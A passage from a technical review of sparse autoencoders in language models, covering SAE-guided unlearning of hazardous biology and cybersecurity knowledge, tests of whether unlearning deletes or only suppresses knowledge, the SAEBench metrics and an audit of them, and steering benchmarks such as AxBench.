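In one experiment, Muhamed and colleagues chose SAE features without the example texts that a trained probe needs. They searched a public collection of feature labels for "biology" and "cybersecurity" and used the 20 most relevant features for each. This still beat RMU, but they had to try out thresholds and ended up with 60% for biology and 20% for cybersecurity. Someone without test questions would not know which threshold to use. Asking a language model whether a prompt is about dangerous biology also requires no training examples.

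Conditional suppression may suit habits better than knowledge. In a code-generation case study, Karvonen and others used features to keep a model from writing regular expressions, which are compact patterns for matching text. Here too, a simple alternative is a short program that finds regular expressions in the code and prompts the model for another version. Suppression may also leave the model's knowledge of how regular expressions work intact.

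### Training the suppression into the weights

Anyone with the model's weights can switch off a clamp, so two groups used features to guide fine-tuning instead. The fine-tuned model then runs without an SAE.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, modified RMU. Their method, SSPU, builds RMU's random target vector only from the directions of features that are least active on the dangerous text. It also discourages weight changes that lie outside the directions of the most active features. If the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length one that span those directions, and δ is the change in the weights, the penalty is:

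‖(I − UUᵀ)δ‖²

On gemma-2-2b-it, SSPU lowered accuracy on WMDP-cyber from 37.6% to 23.9%, compared with 27.1% for RMU. Random guessing gives 25%, so RMU had already removed most of the accuracy above chance, and a score slightly below 25% doesn't show more unlearning than a score of 25%. SSPU also did slightly less damage to other abilities, averaging 48.7% on tests of general knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics, compared with 47.6% for RMU.

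These differences are small, and Wang and colleagues list only one setting for RMU. SSPU uses the same main values, which makes the comparison even-handed but doesn't show how well RMU can do. Their SAE baseline, which pushes the model along a single feature's direction, is much weaker than the methods above and reduced the mathematics score to zero. The main comparison also lacks a version of SSPU that uses random directions instead of features, so the gain could come from restricting the updates rather than from using features to do it.

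The evidence from Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, is stronger. They look for features that are active much more often on dangerous text than on harmless text from the same field, and keep those whose total activation is also much higher there. They then fine-tune the model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, to minimise:

α·L_unlearn + β·L_retain + γ·L_coherence

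The first term is mainly the average activation of the selected features on dangerous text. The second is the term RMU uses on harmless text, and the third applies that same term to a small set of sentences about the field, to keep the model's writing fluent. The baselines were RMU and ELM, which trains the model to treat the dangerous topic more like a harmless one.

| Model and method | WMDP-bio | Harmless biology | All of MMLU | Fluency (0 to 2) |
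|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unmodified | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B, unmodified | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 |
| ELM | 27.8% | 40.5% | 35.8% | 0.14 |
| RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 |
| CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 |

Farrell and colleagues did not run the test in the harmless biology column, which uses school and college questions. On this test, CRISP loses 2.7 points in Llama and 0.8 in Gemma, while RMU loses 9.1 and 6.5. Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 settings for each method, chose among them using half of the questions and reported results on the other half. The baselines therefore got as much tuning as CRISP.

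A classifier could not replace the features here, because the finished model has no gate. The relevant comparison would be with the same training using directions found another way, such as by linear probes. Without that comparison, some of CRISP's advantage may come from other parts of its method. For example, RMU has no coherence term, which could explain part of CRISP's advantage in fluency.

The results for cybersecurity are weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, CRISP gets 49.0 on the paper's overall score and RMU gets 44.8, both worse than the unmodified model's 52.6.

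CRISP selects features by their activity. In Gemma, two of the features it selected had puzzling labels, one about flowers and one about financial crises. The "flower" feature is also active on text about viral replication, and the "financial crisis" feature on text about poisoning and terrorism. A person choosing features by label would have missed both, and suppressing them may also affect how the model handles flowers and financial crises.

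### Training the SAE for its target

All of these methods take the SAE as given. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, argue that an ordinary SAE is poorly suited to narrow requests, such as forgetting one person. Suppose each activation vector is a sum of uncorrelated concepts, concept j has average squared length Eⱼ, and the SAE captures a share Cⱼ of it. Under some further idealised assumptions, the reconstruction error is:

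Σ Eⱼ(1 − Cⱼ)

If general language structure has an E of 300 and the facts about one author have an E of 1, capturing one more percent of the language structure reduces the error by 3, while capturing all the facts about the author reduces it by only 1. In a small Qwen model, the researchers removed the background directions from the target data and compared the three strongest background directions with the three strongest that remained. The ratio was about 329. Removing the strongest directions always leaves weaker ones, but they report a far larger gap than for a random split of the same data.

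Their method, SCALPEL, adds a loss that rewards features for telling the target apart. For each token, it compares the pattern of feature activations with those of other tokens. If A⁺ measures the total similarity to tokens about the same author and A⁻ the total similarity to background tokens, the added loss is:

−log(A⁺ / (A⁺ + A⁻))

It is small when an author's tokens share features that the background doesn't use. SCALPEL also reserves part of the dictionary for such features and subtracts their contribution from the activation vector when they are active. In an ordinary SAE, the five most selective features per author were on average 1.9 times as active on that author's tokens as on the background. In SCALPEL, they were 24.5 times as active.

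The researchers tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. The figures below come from the tuning stage. They show how much more probability the model gives to right answers about the material it should keep than to right answers about the authors it should forget:

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
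| Contrastive SAE without the reserved part | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| SCALPEL | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| RMU | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Tuning effort was similar, with 25 trials for each SAE method and 20 for RMU. The new training objective turns a useless intervention into one that performs as well as RMU, but no better. The ordinary SAEs in this comparison were small, with at most 8,192 features, and were trained for the experiment, so the result may not carry over to large public SAEs.

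This success may also be weak evidence about SAEs in the usual sense, because SCALPEL learns from labelled examples of what to forget and what to keep, which is the information a classifier gets. A feature trained to respond to one author and not to others is close to a classifier for that author. The baselines don't include the obvious alternative, which is to train one linear probe per author and remove the probe's direction when it fires.

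*SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar step for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Because of feature splitting, a researcher using an ordinary SAE has to search for the right combination of features to suppress a concept such as "bears". SAEmnesia first trains an SAE in the usual way, then uses the words in the prompts as labels to train one chosen feature per concept to be active whenever that concept is present. To erase bears, it multiplies the bear feature's activation by a negative number whenever that activation is above average.

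On a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 styles, Cassano and colleagues report a 9.22% improvement in unlearning objects over SAeUron, an earlier method that uses an unsupervised SAE. The improvement was 28.4% when they removed nine objects in sequence. Searching for good settings took 96.67% less work. Both methods use SAEs, so these figures show the value of labels rather than of SAEs themselves. A prompt filter could also catch the word "bears", but not a prompt that evokes a bear without naming it.

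### Deleted or only suppressed?

Like the earlier clamps, SAEmnesia and SCALPEL leave the stored knowledge in place, as Cassano et al. and Zehavi et al. acknowledge. Methods that change the weights may remove the knowledge, but researchers have to test whether they do.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, built such a test with SAEs as the measuring instrument. They took an image classifier, applied 12 unlearning methods to make it forget one class, such as birds, and identified the SAE features most specific to that class. They then ran the original and the unlearned model on the same images and moved these features in the unlearned model towards their original values:

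restored value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

If the later layers then recognise birds again, the researchers conclude that the method suppressed the class rather than deleting it. On each of two datasets, eight of the 12 methods recovered to above 80% accuracy on the forgotten class for at least one layer, most of them from at or near zero. A method that resets layers of the network stayed at zero throughout.

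The general warning is sound, since an accuracy of zero is weak evidence of what a model still represents. But the test probably overstates how much information survived unlearning. The factor of 10 pushes features far beyond their original values. For example, the formula sets a feature to 8.2 if it is at 0.2 in the unlearned model and 1.0 in the original. The added information also comes from the original model, so it may account for part of the recovery.

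The retraining result makes this concern more serious. Jang and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained network without any birds, and the test still "restored" 96% to nearly 100% accuracy on them. They attribute this to general bird features that survive from pretraining, which is plausible. But this model never learned the bird class in fine-tuning, so a high score alone can't show that an unlearning method failed to remove what fine-tuning added. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the later layers can't use the transplanted features.

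For language models, a simpler check is to reword the questions. When Wang and colleagues put the cybersecurity questions into new settings, such as stories, the model with one suppressed feature answered 33–42% correctly, up from 30% on the original wording. Suppressing a single feature therefore worked less well when the same questions were reworded. With SSPU, the model answered at most 25% of the reworded questions correctly.

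Muhamed and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on the WMDP-bio questions could undo the unlearning. The RMU model quickly regained its accuracy and eventually did better than the original model after the same fine-tuning. Guardrails that were active only after fine-tuning protected the original model less the longer it had been fine-tuned. When they were also active during fine-tuning, accuracy stayed at chance for more than half of the training and then rose. With RMU and guardrails combined, accuracy stayed near chance throughout.

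This is useful evidence for a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, where they can't remove the guardrails. It is weaker evidence about whether the knowledge was deleted. Fine-tuning on the test questions teaches the answers, as Feng and colleagues' objection to such tests would predict, so the RMU model's recovery doesn't show how much knowledge RMU had left in it. And a model that still scores at chance while a filter is active may have relearned everything.

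CRISP would be the most interesting method to test, because it combines the best results with a lasting change to the weights. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge may remain and leave resistance to deliberate extraction for future work. This is a concern because CRISP trains against a fixed set of features. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did the same, and misalignment gradually returned through other directions. Low activations on CRISP's chosen features could mean that the model has lost the knowledge or that it now represents the knowledge elsewhere.

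## Turning the tests into benchmark scores

Most of the experiments so far compared SAEs with other methods. Someone designing a new kind of SAE wants to know instead whether it is better than existing SAEs, and needs scores that a program can compute for hundreds of SAEs. Researchers turned SHIFT and the unlearning experiment into such scores in 2024 and 2025. A 2026 audit found that two of the scores often rank SAEs wrongly.

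### Spurious correlation removal

SHIFT needs a person to judge each feature, which is too slow for a benchmark. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) replaced the person with a language model, which rated from 0 to 4 how strongly each feature related to gender and to each profession. The model's ratings agreed moderately with human ratings, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

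They also tried a cheaper version without any judge. It trains a second linear probe, with weights w, to detect the spurious signal itself, and ranks the features by their influence on that probe. For gender, the influence of feature i is:

(vᵢ·w) × (average fᵢ for women − average fᵢ for men)

If vᵢ·w is 0.5 and the feature's average activation is 2.0 on women's biographies and 0.4 on men's, its influence is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. A feature that is equally active on both gets zero. The program then ablates the N features with the largest influence in either direction and computes the spurious correlation removal score (SCR):

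SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, A_abl is its accuracy after the ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained on balanced data. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves. For the original SHIFT experiment, it would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. Ablating only the ten embedding features, which are effectively a list of gendered words, would give (85.6 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.76.

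Scores with and without the language model's filter had a correlation of 0.81, and the later benchmark omits the filter. This saves money but removes the part of SHIFT that made it a test of interpretability. SCR uses gender labels to choose features, as in the feature skyline, so nobody has to understand them. It therefore tests only whether a few features carry most of a concept.

SAEs did well on that test in Pythia-70M. With a single TopK SAE at layer 4, the researchers raised profession accuracy from 59% to 90%, slightly higher than with the original set of SAEs at many places in the model. But in Gemma-2-2B, the biased probe already relied mainly on profession and classified professors and nurses with 86% accuracy, so there was little to correct. The researchers therefore reversed the task and ablated profession features to make the probe better at detecting gender. The reversed task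 is a reasonable way to compare SAEs, though few people would want the classifier it produces.

### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR requires datasets with two labels that can be made to coincide. The same researchers introduced targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which works on ordinary datasets with several classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. The program trains one probe per class, finds the N features that contribute most to each probe, and ablates them. Ablating the features for dentists should greatly reduce the dentist probe's accuracy without affecting the other four probes.

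Let Aⱼ be the accuracy of the probe for class j, and Aᵢⱼ its accuracy after ablating the features for class i. The score is:

TPP = average of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) for i = j, minus average of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) for i ≠ j

Both the 2024 paper and the later *SAEBench* paper print the differences the other way round, as Aᵢⱼ − Aⱼ, which would make good scores negative. The published scores follow the version above. For example, a results file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, gives these figures for one SAE in Gemma-2-2B:

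| Dataset | Features ablated | Accuracy lost by the intended probe | Accuracy lost by the others | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 10 | 0.404 | 0.130 | 0.274 |
| Biographies | 500 | 0.463 | 0.373 | 0.090 |
| Product reviews | 10 | 0.145 | 0.016 | 0.129 |
| Product reviews | 500 | 0.431 | 0.057 | 0.374 |

With 10 features, the SAE seems better at separating professions than product categories. With 500, it seems better at separating product categories, because the side effects on other professions nearly tripled while the intended drop in the product probes' accuracy grew much larger. The choice of N therefore matters a great deal, and no value is obviously right, since nobody knows how many features a good SAE should have for "dentist".

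SCR and TPP set features to zero instead of clamping them to negative values. The tests are therefore stricter than the unlearning experiments, because any part of a concept that remains in other features or in the SAE error lowers the score.

### The unlearning score

The third score automates Farrell and colleagues' experiment. The program tries 16 versions of the intervention, clamping 10 or 20 biology features at four strengths, with two thresholds for how often a feature may be active on Wikipedia text. It considers only the versions that keep more than 99% of the accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions, and the SAE's score is the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among them. For example, if one version keeps 99.5% of the MMLU accuracy and gets 70% on WMDP-bio, and a stronger one keeps 96% and gets 30%, the score is 70%.

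Allowing so few side effects makes the scores of different SAEs comparable. But like the original experiment, the score includes no test on harmless biology and doesn't show whether the model lost knowledge or its answers were disrupted. The score also depends heavily on the layer. Public SAEs from layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B scored close to zero, whatever their size.

### What SAEBench found

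*SAEBench* combines these three scores with five others: reconstruction, label quality, absorption, sparse probing, and RAVEL, which tests whether features can change one fact about a city or person without changing others. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. They trained all the SAEs for each model on the same data in the same order. Each SAE had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, and the average number of active features ranged from 20 to about 1,000.

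The main finding was that better reconstruction did not reliably go with better results on the other scores. The clearest example is the Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls. Its features have a fixed order, and during training the first few thousand have to reconstruct the activation vector by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and finally the whole dictionary. If x̂_w is the reconstruction from the first w features, the loss contains the sum:

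Σ ‖x − x̂_w‖², for example over w = 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768

This discourages absorption. In the earlier example, x = s + t stood for the word "short", with s for "starts with S" and t for the word itself. Suppose the smallest group contains the general feature for s but not the feature for "short". If the general feature is off, the smallest group reconstructs nothing and its squared error is ‖s + t‖² = 2. If the feature is active, the error falls to ‖t‖² = 1. The full dictionary could reconstruct x either way, but the smallest group's error favors keeping the general feature active.

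When SAEs had 65,000 features and 40 to 200 of them were active, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight scores (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP). They beat other designs by 30–40% on SCR and absorption. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed the activations slightly better. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features instead of the number for each vector. The Matryoshka SAEs often lost their lead when more than 200 features were active, and they had no lead on SCR in Pythia-160M. The researchers suspect that this smaller model represents professions and demographic traits less well.

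Larger dictionaries reconstructed better and had features that were easier to label, but they also had worse absorption. The increase in absorption was slight for Matryoshka SAEs and larger for all other designs, most of which also did worse on SCR. Part of the SCR decline could be an artefact, because ablating 20 features removes a smaller share of a large dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with 5 to 500 ablated features and still found the decline for most designs. They think feature splitting and absorption spread a concept over more features as the dictionary grows.

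Such rankings depend heavily on how the SAEs are trained, as one of the team's corrections shows. In the first release, from December 2024, SAEs with the standard ReLU design had less absorption than newer designs. After the team improved its ReLU training, the ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. The team believes the earlier ones scored well because many of their features never became active.

The paper mainly compares SAEs with each other. It says that other methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks, but that it keeps those tasks to cover different properties. On RAVEL, for example, a supervised method based on DAS scores 0.87, whereas two public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B later scored about 0.70. SAEs did beat some weaker methods. Their features were easier to label than neurons or principal components, and every SAE did better at sparse probing than single entries of the residual stream.

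### Five requirements for a score

In May 2026 Chanin, one of the authors of *SAEBench*, published an audit of its scores. He argued that a good score should:

- agree with the true quality of an SAE where someone can measure it,
- rise as the SAE trains,
- stay the same when a researcher repeats the evaluation with another random seed,
- separate different SAEs by much more than its own fluctuations,
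- and rank SAEs the same way under settings that are supposed to be interchangeable, such as the number of ablated features.

He applied these requirements to label quality, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and two versions of sparse probing. The newer version, sae-probes, uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets instead of five. He left out absorption because it diagnoses one specific defect, and the unlearning score because it needs a chat model. The audit therefore doesn't show whether the unlearning score is reliable.

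To measure the noise, Chanin evaluated one public SAE five times. Since the SAE never changed, any difference between the runs came from the evaluation, such as from how it trained its probes. If the standard deviation over the runs is s, the scores of two SAEs evaluated once each should differ by at least 3.93 × s before anyone concludes that one is better. The multiplier would be 2.77 if the standard deviation were known exactly, but five runs give only a rough estimate.

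| Score | Average | Standard deviation | As a share of the average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, Disentangle score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Label quality | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

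For TPP with 50 features, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself, so a single run gives very little information. The noise in SCR is less serious. A margin of 30% on a score of 0.174 is about 0.05, which is above the smallest reliable difference for 10 features. Noise can't easily explain Matryoshka SAEs' large lead on SCR, although it could explain many smaller differences. Averaging several runs would reduce the noise.

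### Scores that fall during training

Averaging repeated measurements can correct for noise, but not for a score that falls as an SAE gets better. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and computed the scores at 28 points during training. TPP rose for all four SAEs with 10 or fewer features ablated, but fell for all four with 50 or more. SCR with 10 features fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, but not for the Matryoshka SAEs. It fell for all four with 50 or more features.

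In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues reported that both scores rise with training on average, and treated this as evidence that the scores work. Their result and Chanin's could both hold, because the two studies looked at different stages of training. The 2024 SAEs trained on only 200 million tokens, and their SCR reached 85% of its final value within the first 20 million. Chanin fitted his trends to the data after the first 100 million tokens. A score that rises steeply at first and then slowly declines would produce both results.

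The studies differ in other ways too. The 2024 paper used a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and different SAE designs, and its main results included the language model's filter. Without this filter, an SAE with random weights did fairly well on TPP. The researchers attributed this to the SAE having about 9,000 active features per vector, far more than the vector's 2,304 entries. The 2024 results therefore already suggested that an SAE can score well on TPP without having good features.

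Chanin considers the later decline a clear sign of a bad score, because it implies that an SAE gets worse with training. That is plausible, but an SAE can improve in one respect while getting worse in another. Karvonen and colleagues note in their summary of *SAEBench* that absorption increases with training time. If a concept spreads into more specific features as training continues, ablating ten features removes less of it, and a lower SCR would be correct. We can't tell from the falling scores alone whether the SAE got worse or the score is bad.

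### Checking the scores against known features

Synthetic data allows a more direct test of this. Chanin used a generator with 16,384 known directions, some far more common than others. About two thirds form hierarchies in which a specific concept can be present only if a general one is, as "short" implies "starts with S". He trained 35 SAEs of five designs on activation vectors from this generator. Each SAE had 4,096 features, too few to learn every direction, so he assumed it should learn roughly the 4,096 most common.

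He measured the true quality of each SAE in two ways. The first pairs its directions one to one with the true directions and averages their cosine similarity. The second checks whether its features are active when the matching true concepts are present. He then created synthetic versions of the benchmark tasks and calculated how well their scores ranked the 35 SAEs:

| Score | Features used | Rank correlation with true directions | Rank correlation with true activity |
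|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 16 | +0.82 | +0.46 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

The sparse probing row uses concepts that combine common directions with rarer ones that the SAE isn't expected to capture. The correlations with true directions were also positive for other kinds of concept that the SAE is expected to capture.

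TPP does badly here. With 10 features, its scores are unrelated to the quality of the directions, and SAEs with more accurate activity get lower scores at every setting in the table. TPP also tracks quality better when the task involves concepts the SAEs were not supposed to have learned, with a correlation of +0.42 for 10 features.

Even with only 10 features ablated, a perfect SAE, built from the true directions and activations, got a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. One likely reason is that the spurious concept in these tasks has only one or two true directions, and so only one or two features in a perfect SAE. The program then has to ablate at least eight others, which may include features the classifier needs. This problem would be much worse with 500 features. Gender in real biographies involves many more features, 55 in the original SHIFT experiment, so the synthetic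 result may overstate how badly SCR does on language models. It still shows that SCR can penalise an SAE for representing a concept compactly, which the score was meant to reward.

The correlation for SCR was still positive with 20 features and turned negative at 50. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 for their main results and had warned that the differences between designs break down at 500. The audit therefore undermines the results they emphasised less than the last row of the table suggests. Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 on variants of the synthetic data. But he trained only five SAEs per variant, and correlations based on so few can vary this much largely by chance.

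### An error that the most reliable scores miss

Chanin recommends sae-probes and advises against SCR and TPP, but one of his control experiments shows why sae-probes can't replace them. He shuffled the directions in a public SAE, so that each feature kept its activations but got another feature's direction. Ablating or clamping such a feature would change the model's activations along the wrong direction.

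| Score | Intact SAE | Shuffled directions |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Label quality | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL, Disentangle score | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 features | 0.046 | 0.004 |

Sparse probing and label quality use only the activations, so they can't detect the damage. SCR and RAVEL detect it easily. TPP also falls, but this is weaker evidence because its score for the intact SAE had a standard deviation of 0.029. Activations may be all that matters for detecting harmful prompts, while unlearning, SHIFT and circuits also require the right directions. Of the scores Chanin audited, only RAVEL's Disentangle score both tests the directions and has little noise. He couldn't check it on synthetic data because it needs a real language model.

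### Telling similar SAEs apart

Designers usually compare SAEs that differ in one setting. To imitate this, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested groups each training step used. He trained each version three times from different random starts and asked how much of the variation in each score came from the version, as opposed to the random start or fluctuations during training:

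share = V_version / (V_version + V_start + V_fluctuation)

Here V is variance. Pure noise would produce a share above 0.20 less than once in a thousand times. Only seven of the 34 scores had a share above 0.20: four basic measures related to reconstruction, sae-probes with one and with five features, and RAVEL's Disentangle score. SCR with 10 features had a share of 0.09. Each of the three random starts also produced a different winner on that score, although this would happen fairly often by chance.

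A low share doesn't prove that a score is bad, because the four versions may be about equally good at what it measures. But a designer who trains each version once and picks the one with the highest SCR is mostly picking a lucky random start. When Chanin compared the four very different SAEs from the longer training run, the scores agreed with each other moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the four similar SAEs.

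### Which conclusions still stand

The audit weakens several conclusions from *SAEBench*. The lead of Matryoshka SAEs on TPP is now weak evidence that they separate concepts better. Their lead on SCR is better evidence, because it was large and appeared at settings where SCR still tracked quality on synthetic data, but it is no longer strong evidence. Their results on RAVEL, which has little noise, and on absorption, which Chanin didn't audit, still support the claim. The claim that most designs get worse as they get larger now depends mainly on the absorption results.

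*SAEBench* also reported the unexpected finding that TPP favours SAEs with more than 400 active features per vector. The untrained SAE with 9,000 active features did well too, so this finding may reflect how TPP works more than how sparse an SAE should be.

The main conclusion, that reconstruction is a poor guide to other qualities, also loses some support. If SCR and TPP scores are partly noise, they would correlate imperfectly with reconstruction even if reconstruction measured quality perfectly. But other results still support the conclusion. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly worse but do better on RAVEL, and most of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on synthetic data missed nearly all the true directions despite decent reconstruction.

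None of this shows that SAE features are useless. Ranking SAEs and testing whether they are useful require different comparisons. In Chanin's synthetic tests, sparse probing could hardly rank SAEs on detecting single concepts because almost every trained SAE did so with over 99% accuracy, although their true quality varied widely. sae-probes ranks SAEs more reliably than the other probing and ablation scores, yet on the same 113 datasets Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE features added nothing to ordinary probes. A ranking can't show this because it compares SAEs only with each other, not with ordinary probes or other rival methods.

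## Finding unknown flaws and acting on known concepts

Most of the tests so far started from a known concept, such as gender, harmful intent or biology. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this explains the disappointing results, because SAEs may be weak tools for acting on known concepts but are strong tools for discovering unknown ones.

A concept is known if the researcher starts the task with it, as when she checks whether a text mentions dogs. It is unknown if the task is to find it, as when she looks for what popular headlines have in common. She may already understand an unknown concept and just not be able to say beforehand that it answers her question. For example, she may know what surprise is without knowing that it attracts clicks.

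Peng and colleagues give two main reasons why SAEs should do better at discovery than at acting on known concepts. First, there are many other ways to act on a known concept, such as prompting a model or training a probe, but few ways to list thousands of candidate concepts and pick out the relevant ones. Second, errors matter less in discovery. If a feature for protests misses a third of the headlines about protests, a detector built on it misses them too. But a researcher who uses the feature only to form a hypothesis can have every headline labelled for protests and test the hypothesis on those labels.

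The evidence doesn't divide neatly between these two uses. CRISP used SAE features to unlearn a known subject and preserved more harmless biology knowledge than RMU did. Principal components worked better than SAE features for finding the unanticipated directions behind emergent misalignment. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may also be useful for known concepts.

### Steering and detection in AxBench

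*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods for detecting concepts in text and for steering a model towards them. The tests used the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE features, so each was supposed to have its own feature. A language model helped produce 144 training examples for each concept, half of them containing the concept. The test texts for detection included misleading ones that used a related word with a different meaning.

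In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it to bring in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with 1, 2 and 2 points scores 1.5, and an answer with 0 points on any of the three scores 0. These are averages over the four layers:

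| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen on the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction jointly for detection and steering.

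The detection results reflect the quality of the labels more than the quality of the dictionary. Choosing the feature that best separated the training examples, instead of the one with the matching label, raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. That is still slightly below the linear probe, and a classifier that only counts words did about as well, so even the higher score is unimpressive.

For steering, choosing a feature in this way didn't help. Prompting did more than five times as well as SAE features, and the difference in means also beat them. But SAE features steered better than the linear probe, which was among the best detectors. So a direction that separates texts with a concept from texts without it evidently doesn't always make the model produce the concept.

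Prompting has an advantage here because developers trained these models to follow instructions. It is the right comparison for someone who wants a chatbot to talk about a topic such as bridges, but the difference in means is a better comparison for testing whether features capture concepts. Wu and colleagues also concede that the poor results are partly due to the automatic labels, which often describe single tokens instead of broader ideas.

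### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, reply that the wrong features were tested. Some features mainly detect patterns in the input, and others mainly promote certain words in the output. For example, one feature in Gemma-2 is active on the word "primary". When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model repeated the word "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Another feature promotes the word "hair". When they amplified it to a suitable strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

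To find features of the second kind, Arad and colleagues list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most. They then amplify the feature while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,". Let p be the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, r its rank among all possible next tokens, and V the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in this quantity:

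(1 − r/V) × p

If the feature raises a token from a negligible probability to 0.4 and puts it near the top of the ranking, the score is about 0.4. The test needs no labelled examples and runs the model only once per feature.

The researchers then repeated the steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features above a threshold:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, from AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |
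| LoRA, from AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, from AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE features, from AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but their baseline is the original AxBench figures. When they reran the test with unfiltered features, the scores were already much higher than those figures, perhaps because they sampled different instructions and used another language model as the judge. Compared with the rerun, filtering improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. They did not rerun the rival methods under the new conditions, so the comparison with LoRA and ReFT-r1 is only approximate.

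The filter also removes concepts from the test. In another of their experiments, even a threshold ten times lower excluded about 60% of features. The averages for competing methods cover all the concepts, including those with no suitable SAE feature. The higher average doesn't help someone who needs to steer towards an excluded concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They gave a feature the label "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They kept the 50 best matches per site. Steering with these features scored close to LoRA, and level with it on several sites, but still below prompting. They also used Arad and colleagues' output score as a filter,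 but dropping it made only a modest difference, so better labels seem to account for most of the gain.

Both replies show that SAEs contain many directions that steer a model well, which AxBench had given reason to doubt. But both start with the features and then look for concepts those features can be used to steer, whereas AxBench starts with the concept. So the replies are more consistent with Peng and colleagues' distinction than evidence against it. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

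### Question marks and wrong labels

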